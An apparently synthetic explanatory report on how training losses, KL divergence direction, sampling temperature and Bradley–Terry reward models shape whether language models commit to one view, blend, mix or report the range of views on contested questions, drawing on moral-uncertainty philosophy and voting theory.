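# How training objectives implicitly choose between committing to one view and hedging across many

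## Committing, blending, mixing and reporting: four ways to handle disagreement

A large language model learns its behaviour from text that people wrote and from people's judgements of its answers. Those people often disagree. The training objective, which is the quantity that training raises or lowers, determines whether the model favours one view, settles on a compromise, gives different views on different occasions, or describes the range of views. Moral philosophers have studied a similar problem, how a person should act when unsure which moral theory is true, and some of the rules they propose resemble particular training objectives.

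When users ask "Should euthanasia be legal?", an assistant can commit, answering yes to all of them. It can blend, choosing a single position that gives something to several sides, such as that the law should permit euthanasia only for terminally ill adults who have asked more than once. It can mix, answering yes to six users in ten and no to the other four. Or it can report, explaining in one answer what supporters and opponents believe and why.

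OpenAI wants its models to handle this question by reporting. The example comes from the Model Spec, the public document in which OpenAI (2025) describes how its models should behave and instructs them to present laws, social norms and cultural perspectives "without taking a stance". The instruction has limits. If asked whether slavery should be legal, the assistant should clearly state that it is wrong, and if asked whether tall people should be allowed to play sports, it should just say yes. These passages come from the version of 27 October 2025. OpenAI has since revised the document, and the version of 29 October 2026 reorganises the guidance around five values, according to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The default seems to be unchanged. A Taiwanese news report by 林 (2026), *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理*, describes objectivity as still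 a strong default, which users and developers can override by explicitly asking for a viewpoint. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with an older one and found the two philosophically and practically similar.

In practice, assistants are less consistent. *Confirming Our Biases?* (2026) found rates of balanced reasoning between 0 and 11% depending on topic, model and setting. Most were zero, although the models tended to avoid a plain yes or no on abortion and LGBT rights. So the same model may commit on one topic and report on another. A default of neutrality also doesn't guarantee an even-handed answer. In *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026), a large study of how people rate AI responses on US political issues, the default answers of GPT, Gemini, Claude and Llama leaned liberal.

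In everyday speech, blending, mixing and reporting all count as "hedging" because each avoids staking everything on one view, but they have little else in common. Blending takes a position, and someone who opposes all euthanasia will reject even a law limited to the terminally ill. Reporting takes no position and can include views that no centrist would endorse. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites a measurement by Poole-Dayan and colleagues in which a score for how many legitimate viewpoints a model covers had a moderate negative correlation with political neutrality. If covering many views were the same as giving safe, middling answers, the correlation should have been positive.

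A mixing model gives each user a single view, so someone who asks once cannot tell it from a committed one. The 2025 Model Spec includes a borderline case in which a user insists that the assistant pick a side in a debate, and one acceptable reply is that it is flipping an imaginary coin and has landed on yes. Whether this is mixing depends on the answers the model gives over many repetitions. If it answers yes 99 times in 100, it has committed, even if it says it is flipping a coin.

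### Spread across answers and spread within an answer

To count repetitions properly one needs the idea of a policy. A language model does not store one answer per prompt. It assigns a probability to every possible response, and the software then normally draws one of them. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, write π(y | x) for the probability of response y given prompt x, and the policy is the whole set of these probabilities. The chance that a model expresses some view v is the total probability of the responses that express it:

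P(v | x) = Σ π(y | x), summed over every response y that expresses v.

*Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) describes a hypothetical survey on the best way to reduce income inequality, in which 55% of people choose a higher minimum wage, 20% education and job training, 15% a universal basic income and 10% lower taxes on the wealthy. A policy that gives these answers probabilities of 0.55, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10 mixes in proportion to opinion, while one that gives the minimum wage a probability of 0.99 commits. The second policy almost never produces the answers that 45% of respondents chose. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) uses the term "majority-default collapse" for this concentration of probability on one option when the reference distribution gives substantial weight to others. It is a special case of mode collapse, in which a model's responses concentrate on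 one or a few of the acceptable ones.

Since a policy depends on the prompt, a model that commits to one view when the prompt specifies no perspective may still argue the other side on request. Dierking and colleagues therefore distinguish default behaviour from steerability, the ability to express a view faithfully when asked. In their example, an assistant recommends a recipe with animal products by default but switches to a vegan one when it learns that the user is vegan. Committing, blending, mixing and reporting mainly describe default behaviour.

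Probabilities over whole responses can mislead, however, because one response may contain several views. A model might answer the euthanasia question with the same balanced survey, word for word, every time. Its responses have collapsed to a single text with probability 1, but that text doesn't commit to a view. Measuring only the variety of responses would not distinguish this model from one that always says yes.

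There are separate names and separate measures for the two kinds of spread. Variety across repeated answers goes by "distributional pluralism", and variety inside one answer by "Overton pluralism", after the Overton window, the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable. A common measure for variety across answers is entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, where p runs over the share of answers in each category. Five identical answers give 0 bits, and three yeses with two noes give about 0.97. For variety inside an answer, *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) uses coverage:

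coverage = (views in the answer that people actually support) / (all views that people actually support).

If people hold five defensible positions on euthanasia and the answer describes four, coverage is 0.8. Inventing a sixth position does not raise that figure but makes the answer look more pluralistic than it is, so the same paper recommends checking validity as well as coverage.

Training can reduce the spread of views across a model's answers while increasing the spread within each answer. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, put 434 short controversial questions to the raw version of Llama 2, a small model from 2023, and to the chat version, which Meta had trained further to be a helpful assistant. They drew five answers per question from each and had GPT-4 label every answer "yes", "no", "both" or "other". The raw version mostly said yes or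 no, and its five answers often conflicted, which resembles mixing. The chat version mostly gave "both", and did so consistently, which resembles reporting. Average answer length rose from 37 words in the raw version to 412 in the chat version, and the average overlap in vocabulary between answers to the same question rose from 0.17 to 0.36.

The model is old, and "both" is a coarse label that can apply to an answer with only one grudging sentence for the other side. The overlap figure is also hard to interpret, since longer texts tend to share more common words anyway. The stance labels are better evidence, and they are enough to show that variety between answers can fall without reducing the variety of views a reader meets. The fall may still be a loss, because if every answer covers the same few considerations, readers never see the others. For this reason, *Narrowing the Horizon* (2026)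 combines the two ideas and tracks how likely particular themes are to appear at all.

### How training produces a policy

Nobody writes a policy down. It emerges from several stages of training, and people's disagreements enter at each of them.

In pretraining, the first stage, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) over trillions of tokens of text, much of it by authors who contradict one another. This produces a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Developers then fine-tune it on prompts, each paired with a response that somebody has chosen as the target.

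Both of these stages work by lowering a loss function, a number that measures how badly the model's probabilities fit the data. For fine-tuning, Dierking and colleagues give the usual one. With target response y* for prompt x, the loss is

−log π(y* | x), averaged over the training prompts.

With natural logarithms, a model that gives the target a probability of 0.9 has a loss of about 0.11. At 0.5 the loss is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Training adjusts the model's parameters step by step to lower the average loss. The formula has no term for disagreement, so when two examples give opposite answers to the same question, how the model learns to respond depends only on which probabilities lower that average.

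The later stages use scores instead of targets. Human raters compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the raters would prefer. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the assistant so that its responses earn more reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the model this stage started with. (Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the assistant directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model.) A reward model typically gives each response a single score, even when raters disagree, as they might about euthanasia. Reinforcement learning uses that score rather than the raters' individual judgments.

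### Uncertainty about theories and disagreement between people

In *Moral Uncertainty*, the philosophers MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) describe Alice, who could spend £20 on a pleasant meal out or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. Suppose she knows this but is unsure whether she is obliged to give the money away, because she is unsure how much she owes to distant strangers. Her uncertainty is moral, so learning more about bed nets would not resolve it.

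MacAskill and colleagues model such a person using three concepts. A moral theory assesses the options open to her; it may be a complete system such as utilitarianism, or just one consideration, such as whether killing is equivalent to letting die. Her credence in a theory is her degree of belief in it, from 0 to 1. An option's choiceworthiness, according to a theory, is the strength of the reasons the theory gives for choosing it. Some theories only rank options, while others also specify how much better one option is than another. Philosophers disagree about how she should then choose. One proposal, My Favourite Theory, is to act on the theory with the most credence. Another, maximising expected choiceworthiness (MEC), is to choose the option with the highest average choiceworthiness across theories, weighted by her credence in each.

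Alice is uncertain about her own view, which is different from people disagreeing with each other. A doctor may know that half the country opposes euthanasia and still be 95% confident that the law should allow it, and everyone in a village may give the same answer while none of them is sure of it. A survey can measure what share of a population holds a view, but not how much credence the view deserves, and MacAskill and colleagues largely set aside how far other people's disagreement should change one's own beliefs. Anthropic mentions uncertainty and disagreement together when it asks its model, Claude, for good judgement "in the context of moral uncertainty and disagreement". Its guidance is fairly definite, at least on disagreement. Lawfare reports that Claude's constitution prescribes "professional reticence" on contested political and social questions, which in practice means giving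 balanced perspectives instead of advocating for one.

Still, both problems have a set of options, several parties that evaluate them differently, and a weight for each party. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use this similarity by imagining that each theory has a representative in the agent's deliberations and asking what bargain the representatives would strike. The shared formal structure makes it possible to apply a rule from one problem to the other, but it does not justify doing so. Training data contain frequencies of texts or of raters' choices, and treating those frequencies as credences requires a separate argument.

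### Mining Safari

Kaczmarek and colleagues also give an example simple enough to calculate with. In a quarry, 10 giraffes are trapped in Shaft A and 20 canaries in Shaft B, and water is coming in. Blocking Shaft A saves the giraffes and drowns the canaries. Blocking Shaft B does the reverse. Partly blocking both shafts washes debris into them and kills every animal. If the rescuer blocks neither, some giraffes and some canaries survive.

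The rescuer knows all this but is torn between two theories. On Peter Singer's utilitarianism, all creatures with moral standing have the same status, so a canary's life counts for as much as a giraffe's. Shelly Kagan's view is hierarchical, and here it gives a canary's life a quarter of the value. With a giraffe's life set at 1, Kaczmarek and colleagues assign these values:

| Option | Singer's view | Kagan's view |
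|---|---|---|
| Block Shaft A | 10 | 10 |
| Block Shaft B | 20 | 5 |
| Block neither | 16 | 8 |
| Partly block both | 0 | 0 |

(Their story has 6 giraffes and 12 canaries surviving if the rescuer blocks neither, which would make the third row 18 and 9. Their own calculations use 16 and 8. Neither view's ranking of the options changes.)

In the original case, the rescuer is equally torn between the two theories. This report instead gives the rescuer 40% credence in Singer's view and 60% in Kagan's throughout, because rules are easier to compare when one theory has a lead. The theories disagree about the best option but agree that blocking neither shaft comes second and partly blocking both comes last, so splitting the effort evenly can be far worse than the compromise of blocking neither. Committing, blending and mixing all have counterparts in this case: the rescuer can follow one theory,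 look for an option that both can tolerate, or draw lots. Reporting has no counterpart, because an assistant can answer a question by describing the views on it, while a rescuer who only describes the views leaves both shafts unblocked.

The table also sets the value of a giraffe's life at 1 on both views, though nothing in Kagan's theory requires this. We could equally set a canary's life at 1 and a giraffe's at 4. Kagan's column would then read 40, 20, 32 and 0, with the same ranking and the same proportions between the gaps, but next to Singer's unchanged column, Kagan's view would appear to have four times as much at stake as before. Philosophers call putting two theories on a common scale an intertheoretic comparison, and many of them doubt that such comparisons make sense. A rule that adds the columns together needs one, while a rule that uses only the order of options within each column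 does not.

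## What a loss function does with conflicting answers

Suppose 600 of 1,000 training examples answer the euthanasia question "yes", coded as 1, and 400 answer "no", coded as 0. A model that must give one response cannot match every example, and the response with the lowest average loss depends on how the loss function measures error.

Under squared error, a response a costs (1 − a)² against each yes and a² against each no. The average cost is

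0.6(1 − a)² + 0.4a².

The slope of this curve is 2a − 1.2, which is zero at a = 0.6. The average loss there is 0.24, compared with 0.4 for answering 1 and 0.6 for answering 0. So the best answer is 0.6, even though none of the examples contains that number.

Absolute error instead uses the plain distance between the answer a and the label. The average loss is 0.6(1 − a) + 0.4a, or 0.6 − 0.2a, which falls as a rises to 1. Zero-one error is 0 for an exact match and 1 for any miss, so the average loss is 0.4 for answering 1, 0.6 for answering 0, and 1 for answering 0.6, which never matches. Answering 1, a flat yes, minimizes both losses.

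With log loss, the response is a probability. If the model gives yes a probability of q, the average cost is

−0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q).

Suppose a question appears in 1,000 training examples, 600 with the answer yes and 400 with the answer no. If a model gives yes a probability of q, its average cross-entropy loss is −0.6 ln q − 0.4 ln(1 − q). The slope of this loss, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), is zero at q = 0.6, where the loss reaches its minimum of 0.67. A model that gives yes a probability of 99% has an average loss of 1.85, almost all of it from the 400 examples whose answer it gave a 1% chance.

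In general, squared error leads to the mean of the data, absolute error to the median, zero-one error to the mode (the most common answer), and log loss to the whole distribution. The median and mode usually coincide when there are only two possible answers, but they can differ on a longer scale. Suppose five people rate how permissive euthanasia law should be, from 0 to 10, and give 0, 0, 5, 7 and 8. Squared error gives 4, which nobody chose. Absolute error gives 5, because raising the response brings it closer to everyone above it and further from everyone below, so the total distance is smallest when the two groups are the same size. Zero-one error gives 0, a total ban that two of the five people support. Log loss gives a probability of 0.4 to 0 and 0.2 to each of the other three ratings.

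When answers conflict, squared error favors predicting their average, zero-one error favors the most common answer, and log loss favors giving each answer a probability that matches how often it occurs. Absolute error favors the median, which is the majority answer on a yes-or-no question but usually a middle position on a scale.

Squared error and log loss both produced 0.6 in the first example, but the first 0.6 is a position on a scale, so every user receives the same mildly favourable answer, while the second is a probability, so six users in ten get a yes and four get a no. Squared error would also give 0.6 if the output were a probability, so whether a model blends or mixes depends on what the output stands for as well as on the loss.

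### Forward and reverse KL

A language model outputs probabilities, so training it requires some measure of how far those probabilities are from the target's. The usual one is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, and it has two directions. Write p(x) for the probability of answer x in the target and q(x) for its probability in the model:

forward KL: D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x) / q(x)]

reverse KL: D(q ‖ p) = Σ q(x) ln [q(x) / p(x)]

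Both are zero when the distributions match and positive otherwise, although single terms in the sum can be negative.

The important difference between forward and reverse KL is the weight at the front of each term. Forward KL weights by p(x), so an answer that is common in the target and rare in the model adds a large term, and the total is infinite if the model gives that answer no probability. An answer that the target lacks adds nothing directly, but any probability the model puts on it leaves less for the answers the target does contain. Reverse KL weights by q(x), so an answer the model never gives adds nothing, however common it is in the target. If the model gives an answer that the target lacks, the total is infinite.

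For a target of 60% yes and 40% no, four possible models compare as follows:

| Model's probabilities (yes, no, anything else) | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.40, 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99, 0.01, 0 | 1.18 | 0.46 |
| 1, 0, 0 | infinite | 0.51 |
| 0.57, 0.38, 0.05 | 0.05 | infinite |

Dropping the minority answer incurs a modest, finite penalty under reverse KL but an infinite one under forward KL. Forward KL barely penalizes inventing a new answer one time in twenty. *Divergence measures and message passing* (Minka, 2005) calls reverse KL "zero-forcing", because a zero in the target forces a zero in the model, and forward KL "inclusive".

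Log loss is forward KL in another form. Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms*, set out the identity:

average log loss = D(p ‖ q) + H(p),

where H(p) is the entropy of the data, here in natural logarithms. Training cannot change H(p), so lowering the log loss and lowering the forward KL are the same thing. With a 60/40 split H(p) is 0.67, which is why the log loss could not fall below that figure. Both pretraining and fine-tuning on example responses therefore minimise forward KL.

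Imitating people also uses forward KL for a practical reason: it is an average over the target's answers, so a collection of human texts is enough to estimate it. Reverse KL is an average over the model's own answers and requires the target's probability for each one, which a collection of texts doesn't provide. In distillation, developers train a small "student" model to imitate a larger "teacher", which can provide those probabilities, so they can use either direction. Huang and colleagues classify ordinary distillation on the teacher's responses as forward KL. On-policy distillation, in which the student writes the responses and developers score them with the teacher's probabilities, is reverse KL.

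### Fitting one bell curve to two peaks

Textbooks usually illustrate the two directions with a model that is too simple for its data. Suppose opinions lie along a line, with 60% of people clustered around −3 and 40% around 3. In symbols, the target is

p = 0.6 N(−3, 1) + 0.4 N(3, 1),

where N(m, v) is a bell curve with mean m and variance v. The model can represent only a single bell curve, so it cannot match both clusters.

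The target's mean is 0.6 × (−3) + 0.4 × 3 = −0.6. Its variance is 1 from the spread within each cluster plus 0.6 × 0.4 × 6² = 8.64 from the distance between them, or 9.64 in total. If the model uses the curve N(m, v), its average log loss is

½ ln(2πv) + [9.64 + (m + 0.6)²] / (2v).

The squared term is zero at m = −0.6, and the remaining expression is lowest at v = 9.64. Forward KL therefore gives a wide bell curve with the same mean and variance as the data, centred in the gap between the clusters. About 25% of the curve lies within one unit of its centre, but only 5% of the people do. Log loss produces an average here because the logarithm of a bell curve contains a squared distance.

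Reverse KL leads to a very different fit. Put a curve of variance 1 on the larger cluster. Wherever the curve has any appreciable height, the target is 0.6 times as high, so the ratio q/p is 1/0.6 throughout and the cost is ln(1/0.6) = 0.51. The smaller cluster adds nothing, because the model almost never produces a value there. A curve on the smaller cluster costs ln(1/0.4) = 0.92 by the same reasoning. (These two figures ignore a slight overlap between the clusters.)

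| Fitted curve | Forward KL | Reverse KL |
|---|---|---|
| Mean −0.6, variance 9.64 | 0.46 | 0.94 |
| Mean −3, variance 1 | 6.5 | 0.51 |
| Mean 3, variance 1 | 10.1 | 0.92 |

*CoDMD* (2026), a paper on fast video generation, proves in general that when peaks do not overlap, covering exactly one gives a reverse KL of −ln of that peak's weight. The heaviest peak therefore gives the lowest loss of any single peak, and the formula has no term that penalizes leaving out the others.

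However, training may not settle on the heaviest peak. A curve on the smaller cluster is a local minimum, meaning that every small change makes the fit worse, because widening the curve or moving it toward the larger cluster puts probability in the empty gap. A training run that starts near the smaller cluster can get stuck there, so the direction usually called "mode-seeking" may commit to a minority view.

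The same thing can happen without bell curves. Minka considers two yes-or-no variables that always agree: both are 0 with probability 1/4 and both are 1 with probability 3/4. The approximation has to treat them as independent. Forward KL keeps the right odds for each variable on its own but gives 3/8 of the probability to combinations that never occur. Reverse KL avoids those combinations by putting all the probability on both being 1. Minka doesn't consider either approximation inherently better, because the choice depends on which properties of the target one wants to preserve.

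### When the model can fit the target

All of these differences come from the restriction on the model. If it can use two bell curves and adjust their weights, it can reproduce the two clusters exactly, which makes both directions of KL zero. Minka's problem involved this mismatch from the start because he wanted to replace a complicated distribution with one from a simple family that is easier to calculate with.

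The contrast has since spread well beyond that setting. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) traces it to textbooks as far back as MacKay's (2003), while *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026), a paper on training language models to reason, credits Murphy's textbook and Levine's work on reinforcement learning. *KDFP* (2026) applies the labels directly to language models. It argues that forward KL produces "mean-seeking" students, whose responses are diverse but potentially nonsensical, and that reverse KL produces "mode-seeking" students, whose responses may lack diversity but can be specific and accurate.

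Wu, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, object that the argument assumes a student with a single peak. A language model computes a score z for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function:

q_j = exp(z_j) / Σ exp(z_k), with the sum running over all tokens k.

Nothing here prevents "yes" and "no" from both having high probability while every other token has almost none. Wu and colleagues then work out how each direction of KL changes as the score of token j changes:

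forward KL: q_j − p_j

reverse KL: q_j [ln(q_j / p_j) − D(q ‖ p)]

Training converges when these slopes are zero for every token. For forward KL, that requires q = p. For reverse KL, ln(q_j / p_j) must be the same for all tokens, so q must be a constant multiple of p. Since p and q each sum to 1, the constant is 1 and again q = p. In small simulations, training with either direction reached the target within 200 passes through the data, whatever the target's shape.

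The two directions may still take very different amounts of time to reach the target. If a model gives "no" a probability of 0.01 and the target is 0.4, the formulas above give a slope for the score of "no" of −0.39 under forward KL and about −0.04 under reverse KL. If the model starts at 0.0001 instead, the forward slope hardly changes, but the reverse slope shrinks to about −0.0009. Reverse KL would eventually restore "no", but it barely raises its score at first, and real training runs end early. Wu and colleagues trained their students for only 10 or 20 passes.

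*Diversity-Aware Reverse Kullback-Leibler Divergence for Large Language Model Distillation* (2026) argues that the equivalence holds only if the student has enough capacity and training finds the exact optimum, and that these conditions are rarely met in practice. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), a 546-million-parameter student distilled from a 1.82-billion-parameter teacher reached a log loss of 2.42 with forward KL and 2.70 with reverse KL. If both students had reached the same optimum, their losses would be equal. However, the test favours forward KL because it scores the students on nearly the same quantity that forward KL minimises. The gap shows that the students differ, but not that the reverse-KL student dropped whole views.

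A small example suggests how limited capacity might affect a model's answer to a contested question. Suppose a model cannot distinguish two prompts, so it must give both the same probability of "yes", while the targets are 0.9 and 0.3. Forward KL gives the average, 0.60, and reverse KL gives 0.66, so both still hedge. If the first target is 0.999, forward KL gives 0.65 and reverse KL gives 0.95, because reverse KL heavily penalizes putting probability on "no" when one of the targets gives it almost none. Reverse KL can therefore push a limited language model toward one answer, but the strength of the effect depends on the targets and on which prompts the model fails to distinguish. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* similarly finds that reverse KL should stop narrowing a student's distribution when the teacher's distribution is nearly flat.

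The word "averaging" transfers even less well to language models, because no token lies halfway between "yes" and "no" in the way that −0.6 lies between −3 and 3. When forward KL leaves a weak model with too broad a distribution, the model spreads probability over more answers, including some that the target rarely or never gives. A compromise position, such as legal euthanasia for terminally ill adults, becomes likely only if the training examples, or the model's generalisation from them, make it so.

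None of this settles what happens in reinforcement learning. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) points out that a KL penalty there also changes the target.

### Why imitation leads to mixing

A flexible model trained by plain imitation to minimise log loss gives conflicting answers in the same proportions as its data. If the same prompt appears many times, answered yes 60% of the time and no 40% of the time, and nothing in the prompt indicates which answer will follow, the model will output yes with probability 0.6.

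Real data rarely have this form. In fine-tuning, a prompt may appear only once, with one answer. On that example alone, log loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a probability of 1, so a model that memorises its data learns to commit on each prompt it has seen. It learns to spread probability across answers only to the extent that it treats similar prompts as the same question. The prompt may also contain clues about which answer will follow. If religious authors mostly answer no in the training data, the model can lower its loss by answering no to users who write like them. The 60/40 split then holds across all users but not for any particular one.

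Training with log loss leads a model to produce each kind of answer as often as it appears in the examples. If the examples are balanced surveys of opinion, the model will produce balanced surveys too. A developer who wants a model to report the range of opinion can therefore partly achieve this by choosing such examples, without changing the loss.

### How low temperature turns mixing into committing

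After training, a setting called temperature can still change the outcome. The software that draws the model's responses divides every score by the temperature T before applying the softmax:

q_j(T) = exp(z_j / T) / Σ exp(z_k / T).

This has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/T and rescaling so that the total is 1. At T = 1 the probabilities don't change. If a model has learned 60% yes and 40% no, the odds of yes are 1.5 to 1, and temperature changes them to 1.5^(1/T) to 1. The probability of yes is then 69% at T = 0.5, 88% at T = 0.2 and 98% at T = 0.1, and it approaches 100% as T approaches zero. At T = 2 it falls to 55%.

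The same trained model can therefore mix answers at one temperature and commit to one at another, and whoever runs it can choose the temperature without retraining. When two answers are nearly tied, the temperature must be lower before the model commits. A 51/49 split becomes only 60/40 at T = 0.1, but as T approaches 0 the model always gives the likelier answer, however small its lead. If the likeliest response is a balanced survey of the views, a low temperature makes the model give that survey every time.

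Temperature acts on tokens, however, and answers expressing the same view can begin with different tokens. Suppose a model asked whether euthanasia should be legal begins its answer with "Yes" 35% of the time, "Certainly" 25% and "No" 40%, and that the first two always lead to an answer in favour. Answers in favour have 60% of the probability, but "No" is the most likely first token. At T = 0.2 the model answers no 62% of the time, and near T = 0 it always does.

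## How a reward model merges raters who disagree

To learn from raters' comparisons, a reward model needs a rule that connects its scores to their choices. Developers usually use the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians of those names published in 1952. If r(a) is the score of response a, a rater prefers a to b with probability

P(a beats b) = exp(r(a)) / [exp(r(a)) + exp(r(b))] = σ(r(a) − r(b)),

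where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−t)). Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 3 gives 95%. The loss for each comparison is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

This is log loss again, applied to predicting which response wins. If 60% of raters prefer a, the best prediction is therefore 0.6, and a's lead is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41.

The reward model treats disagreement as noise, as if all raters shared one set of scores and sometimes misjudged. When raters split 60/40, it scores the preferred response 0.41 higher, whether the raters are 100 people who find the two responses almost equally good or 60 firm supporters and 40 firm opponents.

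*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rater's judgement but is not an input to the reward model. Examples are the rater's identity, the rater's mistakes, and the rater's instructions, if some raters are told to judge helpfulness and others harmlessness. A response a has value u(a, z), where z is the hidden context, and data comparing a with another response b show only how often u(a, z) exceeds u(b, z) as z varies.

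### Comparisons and ratings can favour different responses

Their main example is a chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users have high incomes and would rather see other content than information about Pell Grants, a US aid programme for low-income students. To put numbers on it, suppose the users value the two kinds of response as follows:

| Users | Other content | Grant information |
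|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0 |
| 20% | 0 | 10 |
| Average value | 0.8 | 2 |

Raters prefer other content to grant information in 80% of comparisons, so Bradley–Terry training scores other content higher by ln 4, or about 1.39. If the developers instead asked for ratings and fitted them by least squares, each score would be the mean rating, because the mean minimizes squared error. Grant information would then score higher, at 2 compared with 0.8.

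A comparison records which response a rater prefers but not how strongly. If the low-income students valued grant information at 3 instead of 10, the average for grant information would be 0.6 and other content would win by both methods, but the comparisons would be the same. So no algorithm can reliably tell from comparisons alone which response has the higher average, however many comparisons it collects. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this in general.

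Averaging ratings assumes that one person's 10 is ten times another's 1, the same kind of assumption needed to put Singer's and Kagan's values for giraffes and canaries on one scale. Averaging also gives full weight to strong preferences, including those of fanatics, and the paper warns that catering to the most extreme raters could be dangerous. Comparisons produce the same ranking as average ratings if raters' departures from the average are independent across responses and equally spread for each response. The Pell Grant case violates this condition because opinions vary far more about grant information than about other content.

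### Why the scores follow the Borda count

With two responses, Bradley–Terry training gives the higher score to the one most raters prefer. With three or more, a response's score depends on how it does against all the others. In the voting rule called the Borda count, a response's count is the share of raters who prefer it to an alternative, averaged over the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry training ranks responses in exactly the order of their Borda counts.

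The proof starts from the slope of the loss. Write p(a, c) for the actual share of raters who prefer a to c. Up to a constant, the slope with respect to r(a) is

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)], summed over every other response c.

At the minimum this is zero, so the model's predicted wins for a, summed over all opponents, equal its actual wins, though any single prediction may still be wrong. A response with a higher score has a higher predicted share of wins against every opponent, so its predicted total, and therefore its actual total, is also higher.

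The theorem assumes a finite set of responses, unlimited comparisons between pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can give each response any score. The loss must also have a minimum, which a small penalty on large scores guarantees. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the theorem's central equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on ranking players in tournaments.

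Suppose 45% of raters rank three responses, from best to worst, as A, C, B, while 40% rank them B, C, A and 15% rank them C, A, B. Then 55% of raters prefer C to A, 60% prefer C to B, and 60% prefer A to B.

| Response | First choice of | Borda count | Bradley–Terry score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 52.5% | 0.07 |
| B | 40% | 40% | −0.27 |
| C | 15% | 57.5% | 0.20 |

C wins even though only 15% of raters like it best. The fitted scores predict that C beats A 53% of the time and B 62% of the time. Both figures are slightly off, but their average, 57.5%, is correct.

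Suppose A argues for legal euthanasia and B argues against it. If C describes both positions, the reward model has learned to favour reporting. If C instead recommends a law limited to the terminally ill, the reward model has learned to favour blending. C wins in either case because most raters rank it first or second. Halpern and colleagues describe Borda as rewarding broad acceptability over strong support, and they repeat the classic complaint that it can favour bland responses over distinctive ones. But C can win only if raters see it. If raters only compare A with B, A wins by 60 to 40 and the reward model favours the majority's view.

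### How the choice of opponents changes the winner

Borda can also reject a response that most raters like best. Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case with three responses, here called D, E and F, which 60% of raters rank D > E > F, 30% rank E > F > D, and 10% rank F > E > D. D beats each of the others by 60 to 40, so its Borda count is 60%. E gets 40% against D and 90% against F, so its count is 65% and it wins. D also has the highest average value in their example, at 6 against 2.8 for E and 2 for F. Voting theorists call a response like D, which beats every other one head to head, a Condorcet winner. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failure to choose the Condorcet winner among the known flaws that preference training inherits from Borda.

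E wins because the candidates include F, an unpopular response. Adding two rewordings of D would reverse the result without any rater changing their mind. If raters are indifferent between the three versions of D, D's count is the average of 50, 50, 60 and 60, or 55%, while E's is the average of 40, 40, 40 and 90, or 52.5%. Rewordings are common because the candidates usually come from a language model, which produces many versions of its most likely answers. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair by Procaccia and colleagues that gives less weight to responses that resemble many others, but it requires developers to decide how to measure similarity.

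Many developers also change the voting rule by replacing split judgements with the majority's choice before training, because they regard the minority's labels as noise. As Halpern and colleagues note, training then follows the Copeland rule, which counts how many head-to-head contests a response wins. D wins both of its contests, so it wins under Copeland, although the same raters elect E under Borda.

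A real reward model also can't score each response independently, because it computes all the scores from shared parameters. In a 2024 result that Halpern and colleagues survey, Ge and colleagues showed that a reward model which adds up fixed features of a response can rank two responses in the wrong order even when every rater agrees about them. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the two responses in this construction have nearly identical features, so ranking them correctly barely reduces the loss, and training misranks them to fit other comparisons. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) reports that Hollender and Kraiczy have since found a reweighting of the loss that prevents this. The Borda theorem is therefore best read as describing the scores that the loss pushes the model towards. On a single contested prompt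 with one or two comparisons, the score depends heavily on how the model generalises from other prompts.

### Learning a spread of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that keeps track of disagreement. In distributional preference learning, it gives each response a range of possible scores. One version outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation s, which define a bell curve. If the scores of a and b are independent draws from their curves, a beats b with probability

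Φ( [μ(a) − μ(b)] / √[s(a)² + s(b)²] ),

where Φ(t) is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of t. Training minimises the negative logarithm of this probability for the response that the rater chose. A second version gives a probability to each of ten evenly spaced scores. In both, the spread represents hidden context, so it need not shrink as data accumulate.

The spread doesn't restore the missing information about strength. In the Pell Grant case, an 80% win rate requires only that the fraction inside Φ equal 0.84. Means 0.84 apart with a combined spread of 1 fit the data as well as means 8.4 apart with a combined spread of 10. Comparisons with other responses can narrow the possibilities, but the general impossibility result still applies.

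The main experiment used a public dataset from Anthropic in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In the original data, the prompt indicated which criterion applied, so the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half by the opposite criterion. They then trained reward models based on Llama 2 and tested them on 187 pairs of responses to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. Each pair had one safe and one harmful response.

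| Reward model | Trained on | Prefers harmful response | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
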